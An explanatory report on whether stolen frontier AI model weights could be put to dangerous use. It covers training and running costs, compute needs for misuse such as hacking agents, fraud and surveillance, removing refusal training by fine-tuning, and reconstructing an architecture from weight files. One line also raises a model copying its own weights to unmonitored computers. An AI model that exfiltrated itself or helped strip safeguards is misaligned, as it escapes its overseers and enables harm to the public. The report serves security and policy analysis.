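# Stolen frontier AI model weights: could thieves put them to dangerous use?

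## What a thief would hold, and what is disputed

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers set during training. They contain everything the model has learned, and developers store them in files that can be copied like any others. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so these are called closed models. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

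Much of the writing on stolen weights is about keeping the files safe. Even people with the same views on security disagree about what a thief could do with the weights.

### What is in the file

A language model generates text by arithmetic. Software first splits the input into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. It converts each token into a list of numbers, combines those lists with the model's weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The formula for the probabilities is p = f(x; w), where x is the text so far, w is the weights, p is the list of probabilities, and f is the architecture, the fixed plan of which numbers the software multiplies together and in what order.

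Before training, w is a set of random numbers. Training runs f over a very large body of text, compares p with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks approve. During this stage the model learns to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools, and decline some requests (refusal training).

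Inference is the running of the finished model to get output. The weights no longer change, and each user only supplies a new x.

This is why a copy behaves like the original. The same f, w and x give the same p wherever the model runs. Two runs may still produce different text, because chips round numbers slightly differently and the software draws tokens at random, but two runs of the original can differ in the same way.

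Developers put system-level safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that screen requests, staff who monitor use, and account bans. They also supply a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. A thief who takes only the weights gets neither the safeguards nor the harness, but does get the effects of refusal training, because that training changed the weights.

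### A finished model, a base model, or one nobody has seen

"The weights" of a company's model can mean several different files, and the choice affects how much work a thief has left to do.

The obvious target is the finished model that runs the public service. It already follows instructions and uses tools, but it also declines harmful requests, so the thief has to get around its refusals. A base model comes from an earlier point in the same process. It has no refusal training, but the thief has to do the post-training that makes it useful, which takes skill and data.

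The remaining possibility is that a thief takes a stronger model that the developer has not released, and so holds something no customer could buy. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic described such a model in August 2026. Anthropic said the model showed a "noticeable improvement" on many of the company's own tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from its earlier Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Its staff used the model heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. At the same time, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

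Some of the companies' capabilities are also secret, which may matter. US officials disclosed in December 2026 that both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. If unreleased models did much of that work, someone with their weights might be able to repeat it. This is a guess, because it is unclear from the disclosure how much the models contributed.

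### Five links

For stolen weights to give a thief usable dangerous capability, five things have to be true together:

1. The thief can run the model, which takes inference compute: enough chips, for long enough.
2. The thief gets it working as intended, at something near the quality that the developer's customers see.
3. The thief removes its safeguards or escapes them.
4. The model can do something dangerous that freely available models cannot.
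5. Somebody turns its output into harm in the world.

If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The chances need to be conditional because the conditions are related. For example, a thief with the money for the chips can probably also hire the engineers. Estimating the five chances separately, as if they were independent, and multiplying them would give too low an answer.

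Unlike the other conditions, the comparison with freely available models determines whether the theft adds to the harm a thief could already do. A thief who cannot run the stolen model can do no harm with it. If the model runs but is no better than a free one, the thief can still do harm, but could have done the same with a download. Writers on AI risk call this added risk the marginal risk. How much a theft could add changes from month to month. In September 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the class of Anthropic's own Mythos models, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

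In general, the people most worried about theft think it almost certain that thieves could run a stolen model, get it to work and strip its safeguards. Any doubts they have are about whether the thieves could then cause real harm. Sceptics focus on how a stolen model compares with free ones, and on how little a thief could earn or learn by running a copy.

### The case for worry

The usual form of the argument comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report examines what it would take to protect the files, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It first explains why the researchers chose the weights over the training data or the code.

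RAND argues that making the weights takes far more effort than abusing them. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated thousands of years of computing time on a single AI chip, spread over many chips, at a reported cost of $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Training also requires a huge body of data, rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for GPT-4, and all the improvements in method that the developer has found along the way. The finished file contains the result of all this, and abusing it has, in RAND's account, "only two prerequisites". One is the compute for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, since many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorise it. RAND concludes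 that abuse without restrictions or monitoring is "eminently feasible".

RAND made this claim in a couple of sentences, as a reason for studying weights, and the research that followed was about theft. RAND did not claim that every frontier model is dangerous. It set aside models whose weights are not critical to secure, described the assessment of large-scale societal risk as a nascent field, and noted that guarding particular copies has no value once a developer has published the model. So the argument is that if a model is dangerous and others cannot get it, whoever steals it can probably use it.

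Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center and is the report's first author, went further in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Nevo acknowledged that a thief needs some understanding of machine learning and that the weights do not always reveal the exact architecture, but called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. Nevo also said that monitoring the developer's service no longer matters after a theft, because the thief is not using the service. The refusals trained into the model do not matter much either, Nevo said, because a thief can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on a small, chosen set of examples.

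Nevo named terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hacker groups as those who might want to use stolen weights to cause harm. As an example, Nevo cited ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that somebody built with GPT-4 within a month of the model's launch in 2023 and gave the goal of destroying humanity. Nevo acknowledged that it did not get far. The example is evidence that some people will try, but it has no bearing on whether they would succeed. Nevo's greatest concern was biology, where a single success could kill on a scale that no other technology allows, yet in August 2024 Nevo still thought it unclear whether language models could be "a game changer" there. Even for those worried about theft, the step from a model's output to actual harm was the least certain.

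### The case for doubt

The doubts are most compact in a blog post by Banerjee, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which describes itself as hastily written: seven minutes of dictation and an hour of polishing. It is a list of motives, and Dave Banerjee is only a sceptic about some of them. (A reader complained underneath that the first two items are really reasons not to steal.)

The first motive to rule out is profit. A state such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI sells access to its own, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. If the stolen model were unreleased, Banerjee expects that its owner would respond by releasing it and offering access at a lower cost than the thief could.

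The thief also wouldn't learn much about how to build the next model, because the weights reveal the architecture and little else. Banerjee allows for exceptions if the model keeps learning while in use or if its developer trained it on internal documents, since a thief could then get trade secrets by asking the model. But anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of those secrets already.

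Banerjee is less sure about resale. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights. But the buyer would face the same two problems, and if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a stolen frontier model is not worth much more than a free one.

There are also real reasons to worry about theft. Thieves could fine-tune away the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance, bioterrorism or weapons development. They could also steal a model that is not yet public. Banerjee imagines a future OpenAI model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that was behind could steal it, run it internally and catch up. Activists might publish the weights on principle, though Banerjee thinks it very unlikely that they could get them. A model might also copy its own weights to computers where nobody monitors it.

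This list conflicts with RAND's argument much less than one might expect. Banerjee and Nevo say the same thing about the removal of safeguards. The points about price and trade secrets matter to a thief who wants to run a business or build a rival laboratory, but someone planning an attack needs neither customers nor insight into training methods. Those points still matter indirectly, because a thief with no commercial motive needs another reason to pay for the operation. Only the point about open-weight models directly concerns misuse.

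Rodriguez, who interviewed Nevo, asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models overtakes them. Nevo agreed that this matters in a competition between countries, but said a thief might still gain years. Nevo thought it irrelevant to misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the company has built a better one.

Nevo's point seems right, but it answers an objection about the developer's next model, while Banerjee's objection is about everyone else's models. Once a free model can do the same terrible thing, the stolen copy no longer adds to the danger. On this view, theft gives the thief a head start, and its value depends on how long it lasts and whether the model can, in that time, make an attack succeed that would otherwise fail. A few months may be plenty for finding and using a software flaw but of little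 use to someone who needs a year in a laboratory.

Banerjee's example of the unreleased model is the hardest for a sceptic to dismiss, because the head start is longer and a state could use that time for research. The example also matches Axios's description of a model that a company uses heavily for its own coding and data generation but does not sell.

### Whether it has happened

Nobody has confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, according to news coverage up to 5 December 2026. Weights have leaked before, notably those of Meta's Llama in 2023 and the French company Mistral's Miqu in 2024, but both developers had been sharing copies fairly freely.

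Several recent events resemble the theft of model weights but are different. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's model Claude to break into OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They reached an internal code repository and then told the company about the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Neither article reports that they took model weights, which are separate from code. The same month, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, in a threat report that The Next Web covered in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The accusation concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of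 a stronger one. Distillation can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities, but it does not transfer the weights.

Attempts at espionage are better documented. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and would continue to, and that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they join. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports this and says the labs have responded in part by recruiting from the CIA and the wider intelligence community.

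On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to keep out criminal gangs but not capable states. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), and Reuters could not verify the report. But Anthropic had conceded much of the reported weakness in an August risk report, which put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the standard of protecting against them.

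The lack of a confirmed case is more reassuring about some kinds of thief than others. A group that published the weights or sold access to them would probably give itself away because, according to Banerjee, a developer can train a secret passphrase into a model and then try it on any suspicious copy. A government that ran the model quietly on its own machines would give the developer no copy to test, and it would have diplomatic reasons to keep the theft secret. In the SolarWinds operation, which Nevo attributes to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the intruders spent an estimated 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone noticed.

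## The cost of making a frontier model and the cost of running a copy

RAND's argument depends on the gap between the cost of making the weights and the cost of using them. The training costs it cited, up to nearly $200 million, are several years old and left out most of what the developers had spent.

### What developers spend

Before the training run that produces a finished model, researchers go through a long period of trial and error. They test ideas on small models and then larger ones, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies divided their spending between this work and the final runs. Denain and Wu wrote the paper for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the costs and computing power behind AI. They estimate that OpenAI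 spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5.

The other two companies are Chinese and much smaller. MiniMax and Z.ai, the international name of Zhipu AI, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over one year, MiniMax had spent $141 million on research compute, 22.6% of it on final runs. Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs.

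The Chinese totals come from the companies, but Denain and Wu had to estimate what each final run cost. They used this formula:

cost = F / (P × u × 3600) × r

F is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, P is the number a chip can do per second at its peak, u is the share of that peak it reaches in practice, and r is the hourly rent of one chip. The 3600 converts seconds to hours. A run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $25 million if the chips reach a quarter of their peak and rent for $2.25 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed for a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35 in the main training and rents between $1.50 and $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $12 million and $56 million, so the percentages are rough. MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to about 12% without its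 video model, whose cost is especially uncertain.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data to July 2026, finds that the price of the most expensive training run to date has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. That is roughly a doubling every year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI found in 2024 across 45 frontier models. Total spending has grown faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though much of that presumably pays for serving customers.

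A thief who steals a model's weights pays for neither the training run nor the research behind it. People often call the training run the costliest step, but at OpenAI in 2024 it was about a tenth of research spending, and working out what to train cost far more. If anything, RAND's comparison understated the thief's savings.

### What a copy leaves out

The weights are a poor record of the experiments that produced them. If a laboratory tries twenty ways of mixing its training data and keeps the best, whoever steals the finished model benefits from that choice but does not learn which mixture won or what was wrong with the other nineteen. The stolen files also lack the training data, the tasks and rewards that the developer used in post-training, and the software that kept thousands of chips in use during the run. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute outside the final runs,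 and much of what it learned from that is missing from the files.

This is Banerjee's point about trade secrets, and the spending figures give an idea of its size.

A copy would still help a rival laboratory in other ways. Denain and Wu write that companies behind the frontier catch up without stealing anything by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a leading model behaves, training on its output, and sometimes just learning that something is possible. A laboratory running the stolen weights on its own machines could study the model from the inside and train on as much of its output as it liked, and nobody could cut off its access. MiniMax, by contrast, had to get Claude's output through Anthropic's service, where Anthropic says it drew more than 13 million exchanges.

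But theft saves a competent laboratory less if it can catch up cheaply anyway. MiniMax spent under 3% as much as OpenAI on research compute, and Z.ai a little over 4%. Denain and Wu looked for signs that such companies skip experiments by copying what works, expecting those that do to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

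A group with no laboratory could not build a good model with $200 million, however long it took, so its alternative to stealing one is to download an openly available model.

### A worked example: Kimi K3

The running cost of closed models is hard to estimate because their developers keep the size secret. The best substitute is Kimi K3, the largest model whose files anyone can inspect. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, and it has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who stole a model of that size would face much the same running costs.

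The chips have to hold the whole model in fast memory while it runs, so memory comes first:

memory = N × b / 8 + s × c + m

N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits that store each one. Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. In the second term, s is the number of sessions that people or programs are running at once, and c is the memory each session takes for its context, the text the model is working on. The last term, m, is the memory for intermediate results and software.

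Storing weights with fewer bits is called quantisation. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight, and cutting a finished model to 4 bits saves three quarters of the memory but lowers its quality somewhat. According to *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), Moonshot avoided this loss by rounding the weights to 4 bits throughout training, so that the model learned to work at that precision. (Dugan works for DigitalOcean, which rents out chips.) At 4 bits the first term is 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8, or 1.4 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. Dugan puts a single user's context at 2 to 15 gigabytes and the rest at about 60 gigabytes, for a total of around 1.5 terabytes.

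According to a user's post on Moonshot AI's download page for the model, the published files mix 4-bit and 16-bit numbers and total about 1.56 terabytes, somewhat more than the formula gives.

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 2.3 terabytes. Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in one such server, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here*, which the developers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models, published when the weights came out. The previous chip, the B200, has less memory, so Kimi K3 needs sixteen of them. It also runs on sixteen of the older H200 chips, spread over two servers, according to vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of configuration instructions. The H200 can load 4-bit weights but has to expand them to do the arithmetic, so using them saves memory but doesn't speed up the calculations. Six B300s would be enough for one user, but the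 software splits each layer evenly across two, four or eight chips, and rental companies offer them singly or in eights, so eight is the practical minimum.

Dugan estimates that about 600 gigabytes remain for sessions once the weights are loaded. A session that uses Kimi K3's full context of a million tokens takes about 15 gigabytes, so 40 fit. About 300 sessions fit with a context of 128,000 tokens, the length of a long book, and 600 fit with 8,000 tokens.

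Speed depends on how much of the model the chips must read for each token. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its weights are split into many blocks and each token uses only a few of them. In Kimi K3, a token uses 16 of the 896 blocks plus some shared parts, or about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the chips read about 52 gigabytes per token instead of 1,400. A huge model can therefore answer quickly, but all of it must be in memory because the next token may need different blocks.

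In vLLM's tests, eight chips produced 111 tokens a second for a single user. Speculative decoding raised that to 331, or about 250 words a second. In this technique, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those it accepts. With sixteen chips, the two speeds rose only to 118 and 370, so a lone user gains little from a second server.

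The cheapest suitable server that Dugan found has eight AMD MI350X chips at about $4.76 an hour each, which comes to $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anybody uses it. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for access to its own copy. To match that price, a renter has to keep the server producing about 700 tokens a second around the clock, which takes many parallel sessions. A single user generating 331 tokens a second without pause would pay about $32 per million. That figure is approximate because it combines the rent for AMD chips with a speed measured on Nvidia chips. At this rent, RAND's estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million, would require more than 2,000 tokens a second.

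A thief with one or two users therefore pays more per token than an ordinary customer does. Dugan calculates that a heavy user of 50 million tokens a month pays at most $750 through the service, and would pay about 40 times as much to rent a server alone. This supports Banerjee's doubt that a thief could compete with the developer on price, but it gives little reason to think the cost would deter thieves. Renting that server for a year costs about $334,000, and the money OpenAI spent on its final training runs in 2024 would have covered 1,500 years of rental.

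### If the stolen model is larger

Kimi K3 may be a poor guide to a leading closed model, which could be several times larger and stored less compactly. The formula's result depends heavily on both unknowns. The last two rows below are for hypothetical models, with rent calculated at the same price per chip.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | Servers of eight B300-size chips | Rent per hour |
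|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights | 4 | 1.4 TB | 1 | $38 |
| 10 trillion weights | 4 | 5 TB | 3 | $114 |
| 10 trillion weights | 16 | 20 TB | 9 | $343 |

A moderately well-funded criminal group could afford even the setup in the last row for a few weeks, since thirty days come to about $250,000. But it would need 72 chips joined by a fast network, which are harder to rent and run than one server. A thief could shrink the model to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. A developer serving millions of people has good reason to shrink its own model too, so the stolen files may already be compact.

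Speed is harder to guess because it depends on how many of the weights each token uses, which is also secret. Epoch AI estimated how many agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) could run at once on the memory that chipmakers will ship through 2027. The estimate was 33 to 171 million for frontier models and up to nearly 2 billion for efficient open models (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two upper bounds imply that an agent running on a frontier model needs roughly twelve times as much hardware as one running on an efficient open model. If the stolen model needs that much hardware, a thief's server could run far fewer sessions than an estimate based on Kimi K3 would suggest.

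The example also depends on having software that can run the model. Moonshot shared the architecture with vLLM's developers before the release, and a thief would have no such help.

### How much compute each purpose needs

A single server is enough for some uses but far too little for others. The next table is based on Kimi K3's memory needs. Where it gives a range, the lower figure assumes contexts of 128,000 tokens and the higher one assumes contexts of a million.

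| Purpose | Sessions at once | Chips | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 1 | 8 | $38 |
| A fleet of hacking agents | 300 | 8 to 64 | $38 to $305 |
| Copies doing research | 10,000 | 272 to 2,000 | $1,300 to $9,500 |

The table's chip counts are minimums, because they are based only on whether the sessions fit in memory, not on how fast they run. If 300 agents share a server that produces 700 tokens a second in total, each gets just over two tokens a second, which is slower than most people read. vLLM's developers reached more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia's 72-chip racks, but they warn that a model split across one server's chips has low total output. A thief who wants fast agents may need several times as many chips as the table lists.

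Still, running 300 hacking agents costs no more per hour than hiring a few good consultants. At the highest figure, a week comes to about $51,000.

In Banerjee's example, a country steals an unreleased model to catch up, using copies of it as researchers. Running 10,000 copies with the longest contexts for a year would cost about $83 million at rental prices, which is cheap for a government. But the copies would also need chips for their experiments, and without them they would spend much of their time waiting. Stealing the model would not solve this problem for a country that is behind because it lacks chips.

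Producing training data is an exception, because it needs only inference. At vLLM's best rate, one 72-chip rack could generate 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each in about a day, as many exchanges as Anthropic said MiniMax had taken from Claude.

Serving a whole country takes far more chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. For now, DeepSeek would use them to answer users, not to train models. The plan depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and it covers only part of what DeepSeek intends for the site. Its scale suggests why a thief is unlikely to set up a rival to ChatGPT.

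### The harms that need few tokens

These numbers give sceptics considerable support. Frontier AI is useful at scale because companies run it on enormous numbers of chips, which a thief does not get by stealing the weights. A stolen model on one server can do the work of a few dozen very good staff, while the developer's chips can do the work of a whole country's staff. On this view, compute limits the damage even if everything else goes well for the thief. Limited compute can also reduce the quality of the work. Kimi K3 "thinks a lot before it answers", in vLLM's words, and scores badly when a token limit cuts it off. A thief who cuts running time gets worse performance than the developer's test results show.

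The usual reply is that some harms need very little compute. The best numbers on this are in Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, a paper by a RAND researcher that argues against relying on compute limits for safety. Puri took several past campaigns and estimated what it would take to repeat each with AI:

- The pro-Brexit botnet, in which 13,000 automated Twitter accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks.
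- An email fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, which cost it over $46 million. Puri assumed 1,000 employees and about ten emails to each.
- Phone fraud with a cloned voice, where the software has to listen, think and speak within a second or two.
- The production of about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail, modelled on the DeepNude app.

Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, sound and image, and measured how much computing each piece took on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. Puri then ran thousands of simulations with different model sizes and message lengths, and widened the ranges tenfold in both directions to be safe. Ten V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for the upper estimate of every campaign.

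Using this as evidence about stolen frontier models has two problems. First, Puri assumed models of under 30 billion weights, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's size, and conceded that nobody has fully proved such models good enough for these campaigns. Ten V100s have at most 320 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to load Kimi K3. Second, if small free models are good enough, a fraudster has no reason to steal a big one.

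The token counts are more useful than the chip counts. Puri's botnet needs 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, or at most 10 million tokens. Kimi K3 on one server would write them in under nine hours, for about $320 in rent. The largest version of the email campaign comes to 12.5 million tokens, which would take about ten and a half hours. Even if the model used ten times as many tokens on reasoning, either campaign would cost a few thousand dollars. For text, one rented server is enough for a campaign of historic size, whichever model it runs.

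Getting advice from a model takes even less compute. A thousand technical questions with answers of 5,000 tokens each would use 5 million tokens, about four hours of the server's time. Puri argues that an attacker who used AI to design a dangerous pathogen might need minimal compute to cause a catastrophe. A shortage of chips would not prevent a model from giving such help, though whether it can is a separate question.

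Puri concedes that for mass surveillance and swarms of drones, more compute does mean more harm. But surveillance may need less compute than one might expect. Suppose a government wants a model to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. That is 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second. At vLLM's best rate, this would take around 600 chips, roughly what the table gives for a modest research effort. Peaks in real traffic would raise the number, but it would still be small for a state.

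A shortage of compute is therefore a weak defence against the misuse that worries Nevo, because dangerous uses often involve only a few important questions.

### Where the chips would come from

The simplest way to run a copy is to rent a server. DigitalOcean offers servers with the right AMD and Nvidia chips in Atlanta, Richmond and Kansas City, and the customer can be anywhere. Companies that run Kimi K3 for themselves need the same kind of server, so the order would not stand out. The drawback for a thief is that renting puts a copy of the stolen files on somebody else's machines and creates a payment record.

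Availability could be a bigger problem than price. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips, and DigitalOcean tells customers to contact its sales staff when its servers are full. But the world's capacity to run AI agents also rose 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Thieves will probably still be able to rent one server for a month, but renting 250 for a year without attracting attention would be harder.

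Someone who only needs an adviser may have a cheaper option. The user who posted the file size of Kimi K3 wondered about using a workstation with a lot of ordinary memory and one or two graphics cards for the most-used blocks. Nobody in that discussion had tried it. A machine that reads 200 gigabytes a second from ordinary memory can read the 52 gigabytes needed for each token about four times a second, so it could produce at most four tokens a second. That is very slow for an agent, but it could still produce about 250,000 words a day. The machine would need more than 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is expensive, but a person could buy it, keep it at home and disconnect it from the internet.

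States have their own chips, and the best-documented site is Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated its size from satellite pictures in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

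To compare sites, they convert each one's computing capacity to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same arithmetic. They estimate that Horinger has about 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as many. Epoch AI estimates from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total in late 2025.

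Horinger is large, though, compared with what a stolen model needs. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a server of eight counts as 20, and the site matches roughly 4,000 such servers. By the earlier table, 10,000 copies doing research with the longest contexts need 250 servers, or about 6% of the site's capacity. At the bottom of the confidence interval for that capacity, the share is 14%. The true share would be higher, because Huawei's chips differ from Nvidia's in memory and software, and a model written for one would lose some speed on the other. But Horinger is a single site, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026.

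China has too few chips to do everything at once. Somala and Bye (2026) calculated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. Fast memory, which determines the minimum hardware needed to run a large model, is scarcer still. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, narrowing to 11 times in 2028. China also gets some chips through smuggling. Trade data cited by Stewart suggest that about $3 billion worth reached the country through Malaysia. If the Chinese government stole a frontier model, it would have to take chips from its own companies' services and experiments to run the model widely, but it could run it for a few thousand chosen users without much trouble.

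## From a file of weights to a working model

Running a stolen model takes software that specifies the calculation, as well as chips with enough memory to hold the model. For a model of ordinary design, the evidence supports Nevo's view that the architecture is a small obstacle. Writing the software for an unusual design takes much more work, unless the thief also steals the code.

### What the file shows and what it lacks

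Developers who publish weights often use a format called safetensors. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, such a file contains a header and raw numbers, but no program. The header lists each tensor's (block of weights') name, number type, shape, and position in the file, according to the specification from Hugging Face, the company that designed the format.

Somebody who knows the field can learn a lot about a model from the names and shapes of its tensors. A tensor with 160,000 rows of 7,000 numbers is almost certainly the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, so the model has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. If the names run from layer 0 to layer 92, the model has 93 layers, as Kimi K3 does.

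But the file usually has no record of steps without learned numbers, such as the activation function, a simple formula that the software applies to each number between two multiplications. Settings can be missing too. The shapes in Kimi K3's files would show that it has 896 blocks to choose from, but not that each token uses 16 of them. People know the second number because Moonshot published it.

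A thief with only the weights would have to find or rebuild the following:

| Missing piece | What it does | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for the calculation | Fixes which weights combine, and in what order | Nonsense, or no output |
| Tokeniser | Converts text to numbered tokens and back | Strings of numbers in place of words |
| Prompt format | Marks where a question, a stretch of reasoning or a tool call begins and ends | Worse answers and failed tool calls |
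| Fast routines for particular chips | Do the arithmetic efficiently | Slow, expensive output |
| Harness | Gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts | A model that can only write text |

Some formats include more. GGUF, which comes from the free software project GGML, is meant to hold everything a program needs to load the model. It can also hold the prompt format, as a short script that lays out messages, tool descriptions and tool results with the right markers, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF*. Someone who stole a GGUF file would get most of what the table's first three rows list. A closed developer has little reason to store its main copies this way, because its own software already has the information.

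### Working out the architecture

In the LessWrong question *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a user asked whether thieves who took an unreleased model with no public information would end up with an "inferior bizarro model". One commenter suggested that the names and sizes of the tensors would reveal quite a bit about the architecture. If the model used the same standard activation function in every layer, a thief could try each candidate and see which did best on some benchmarks. The same commenter doubted that pure brute force would work on a frontier model, because it has too many tensors.

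Another reply put the work at anywhere between "many person-months and millions of person-years", depending on how many new ideas went into the design. That range is too wide to be an estimate, but it seems right that the work depends on the number of new ideas. The example was Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which took a decent-sized effort to get working properly even for people who started with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation.

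Trial and error is more practical than it sounds, because a thief can measure progress without the developer's help. A correctly assembled model gives high probabilities to the words that come next in ordinary text. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before reading it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. A badly assembled model scores in the thousands or worse. A thief can fix one part at a time, keeping each change that lowers the score, which takes far fewer attempts than trying every combination. Small mistakes are harder to find. For example, a wrong setting that only affects long texts won't show up in a test on short ones.

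People who replied also called the scenario unrealistic, arguing that anyone who can steal the weights can very likely steal part of the code too. That is plausible, but a break-in can yield one without the other, as Hacktron's at OpenAI apparently did. The architecture is probably the easiest part to get, for the reasons RAND gave. The fast routines and server software are much larger, and a developer probably writes them for its own chips and network, so a thief who stole them might still have to adapt them.

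### Two leaks that were easy to use

The two best-known leaks were easy to use because the public already had the architecture.

Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and a week later they leaked on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. By 4 March a user had loaded the smallest model, with 7 billion weights, as gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) describes how people then got it running on smaller devices. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, released llama.cpp, a free program meant to run the model on a MacBook with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and Willison had it working on a laptop that night. On 12 March somebody ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. A day later it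 was running on a phone, at 26 seconds per token.

Meta had made this easy by publishing a paper on the models and a public code repository. (Someone posted the unofficial download link there, as a proposed change to the code.) The models' small size also helped. Kimi K3 has 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA.

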